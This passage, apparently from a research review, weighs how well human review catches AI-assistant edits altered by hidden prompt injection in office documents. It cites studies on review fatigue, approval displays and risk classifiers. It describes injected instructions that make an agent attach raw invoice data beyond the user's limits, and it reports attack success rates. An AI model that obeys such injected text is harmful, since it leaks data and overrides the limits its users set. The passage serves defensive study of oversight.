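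General reminders that AI can be wrong may not help much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a notice about how AI changes people's writing before editing an AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some notices described changes that writers tend to dislike, such as making a political opinion seem more extreme, but writers still endorsed the AI's text as reflecting their views. They may have accepted a change of tone in return for clearer writing, which is more reasonable than accepting a wrong revenue figure.

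### Longer lists of changes

When an assistant rewrites a report heavily, the application may mark most of the words. Programmers face a similar problem when they review a colleague's code changes before adding them to a project. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether the order of the files matters by planting two bugs in a change to five files of similar length. The 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

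Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten additional files would lower the odds by about 60%.

Comments are only a rough guide to the quality of a review, because files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The share of files involved in later fixes rose only modestly with a file's position, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. The share was lowest for changes of around ten files, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of very small changes may lack context. A list of changed figures should therefore show the sentence around each one.

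*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two earlier studies that also found reviews less effective for larger changes. But dividing a large change into parts may not solve the problem. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, those who reviewed a divided change reported fewer false problems but did not find more real defects. Grouping a report's edits by section might similarly lead reviewers to report fewer false problems without catching more wrong figures.

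### Who should do the checking

In response to Måløy's findings, Microsoft advised customers to "review AI-generated content before using or sharing it". In *Hidden instructions in the document*, Topfer defends this advice because users only have to read what the assistant wrote, without recognising any hiding technique. Users also know things the platform doesn't. They know what they asked for, and a finance employee may remember that revenue was about $48 million.

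The objection is that this makes users responsible for stopping an attack they cannot see, and that even a halved figure looks normal to someone who asked Copilot to find it. Topfer adds that checking output for accuracy is a different habit from checking whether a document contains instructions for the assistant.

Advice to check AI output can get weaker as organisations pass it on. *Copilot Can See Invisible Ink*, from the help desk of the insurance standards body ACORD, tells staff to give Copilot's output "a quick read" before sharing it. This resembles the opening notice in Li and colleagues' experiment, after which more than 90% of people noticed nothing.

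Microsoft's advice is sensible as a last precaution, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it as a defence. Microsoft has more control over the quality of the review than the user does, because it decides whether Word tracks Copilot's edits by default and whether it makes hidden text visible. It's fair to expect users to question a change that the application clearly shows, though many will still miss it.

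Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. Among participants who had seen the reminders or alerts and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But this figure reflects only stated intentions and excludes the majority who noticed nothing.

### Designs that need less attention

A platform can also ask users to check fewer things and make each check easier. The evidence for four such designs varies in strength, and none seems to have been tested against injected text in office documents.

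| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Interrupt only for serious finds | Tested and in use for coding agents |
| List changed numbers separately | Only proposed; related summaries tested |
| Confirm each important change | Partly tested on students' writing |
| Send widely shared files to a specialist | Only proposed; a separate audit tested |

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by level of risk as the only approach that could offer both high security and few interruptions, but found no product using it. In August, Anthropic made a version of this screening the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,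 Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The experiment with paid testers showed that the classifier catches far more than people do. It did not test whether people decide better when they get fewer requests. They probably would, but even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only about 17% of the time. When an office suite detects something serious, it should therefore choose the safe option itself and let the user reverse it. For example, it could withhold hidden text or keep the old revenue figure until the user approves the new one. OpenAI's Safe Url also rarely interrupts users, but the company's description includes no test with users.

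Listing changed numbers separately would only make information already in the full comparison easier to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on how people approve agents' actions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but injected instructions make it attach a file of raw invoice data. The recipient and the file name both look normal. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions on such requests, using one of four displays.

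| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be chance, since the plausible range for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The summary didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the summary. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had much more reason to be suspicious than an office worker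 would.

These approval rates also affect defences that ask the user about untrusted information. In Motwani's tests, 5% of attacks on Llama succeeded, assuming the user approves 10% of bad requests. If users approved 24%, as they did with Hossain and colleagues' best display, about 12% of attacks would succeed.

Requiring confirmation of each important change helps more if the user has to give a reason. When Tao and colleagues made students write a brief justification for each decision, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41%, while acceptance of sound ones did not fall. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "stronger evidence". Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time for eight suggestions rose from about two minutes to five. The extra time is reasonable for three changed revenue figures but not for 200 changes of wording. No one appears to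 have tested asking for reasons only on important changes.

The case for sending widely shared files to a specialist rests on the InkSync audit, in which auditors found roughly half of the wrong edits that the first person had missed. The auditors were ordinary participants, so a trained reviewer with access to the accounts might do better. Reserving attention for shared work also has a precedent in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, where an engineer describes letting Claude Code work without approvals except on tasks that affect other teams.

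A reproduction number of 2.1 would fall to about 1.4 if a specialist checked everything written by the 20% of affected assistants that spread the most in the file-sharing simulation, and stopped half of those assistants' carriers. Specialists would get used to harmless files too, so a company should occasionally add a harmless test file with a known error to their queue and measure how often they find the error.
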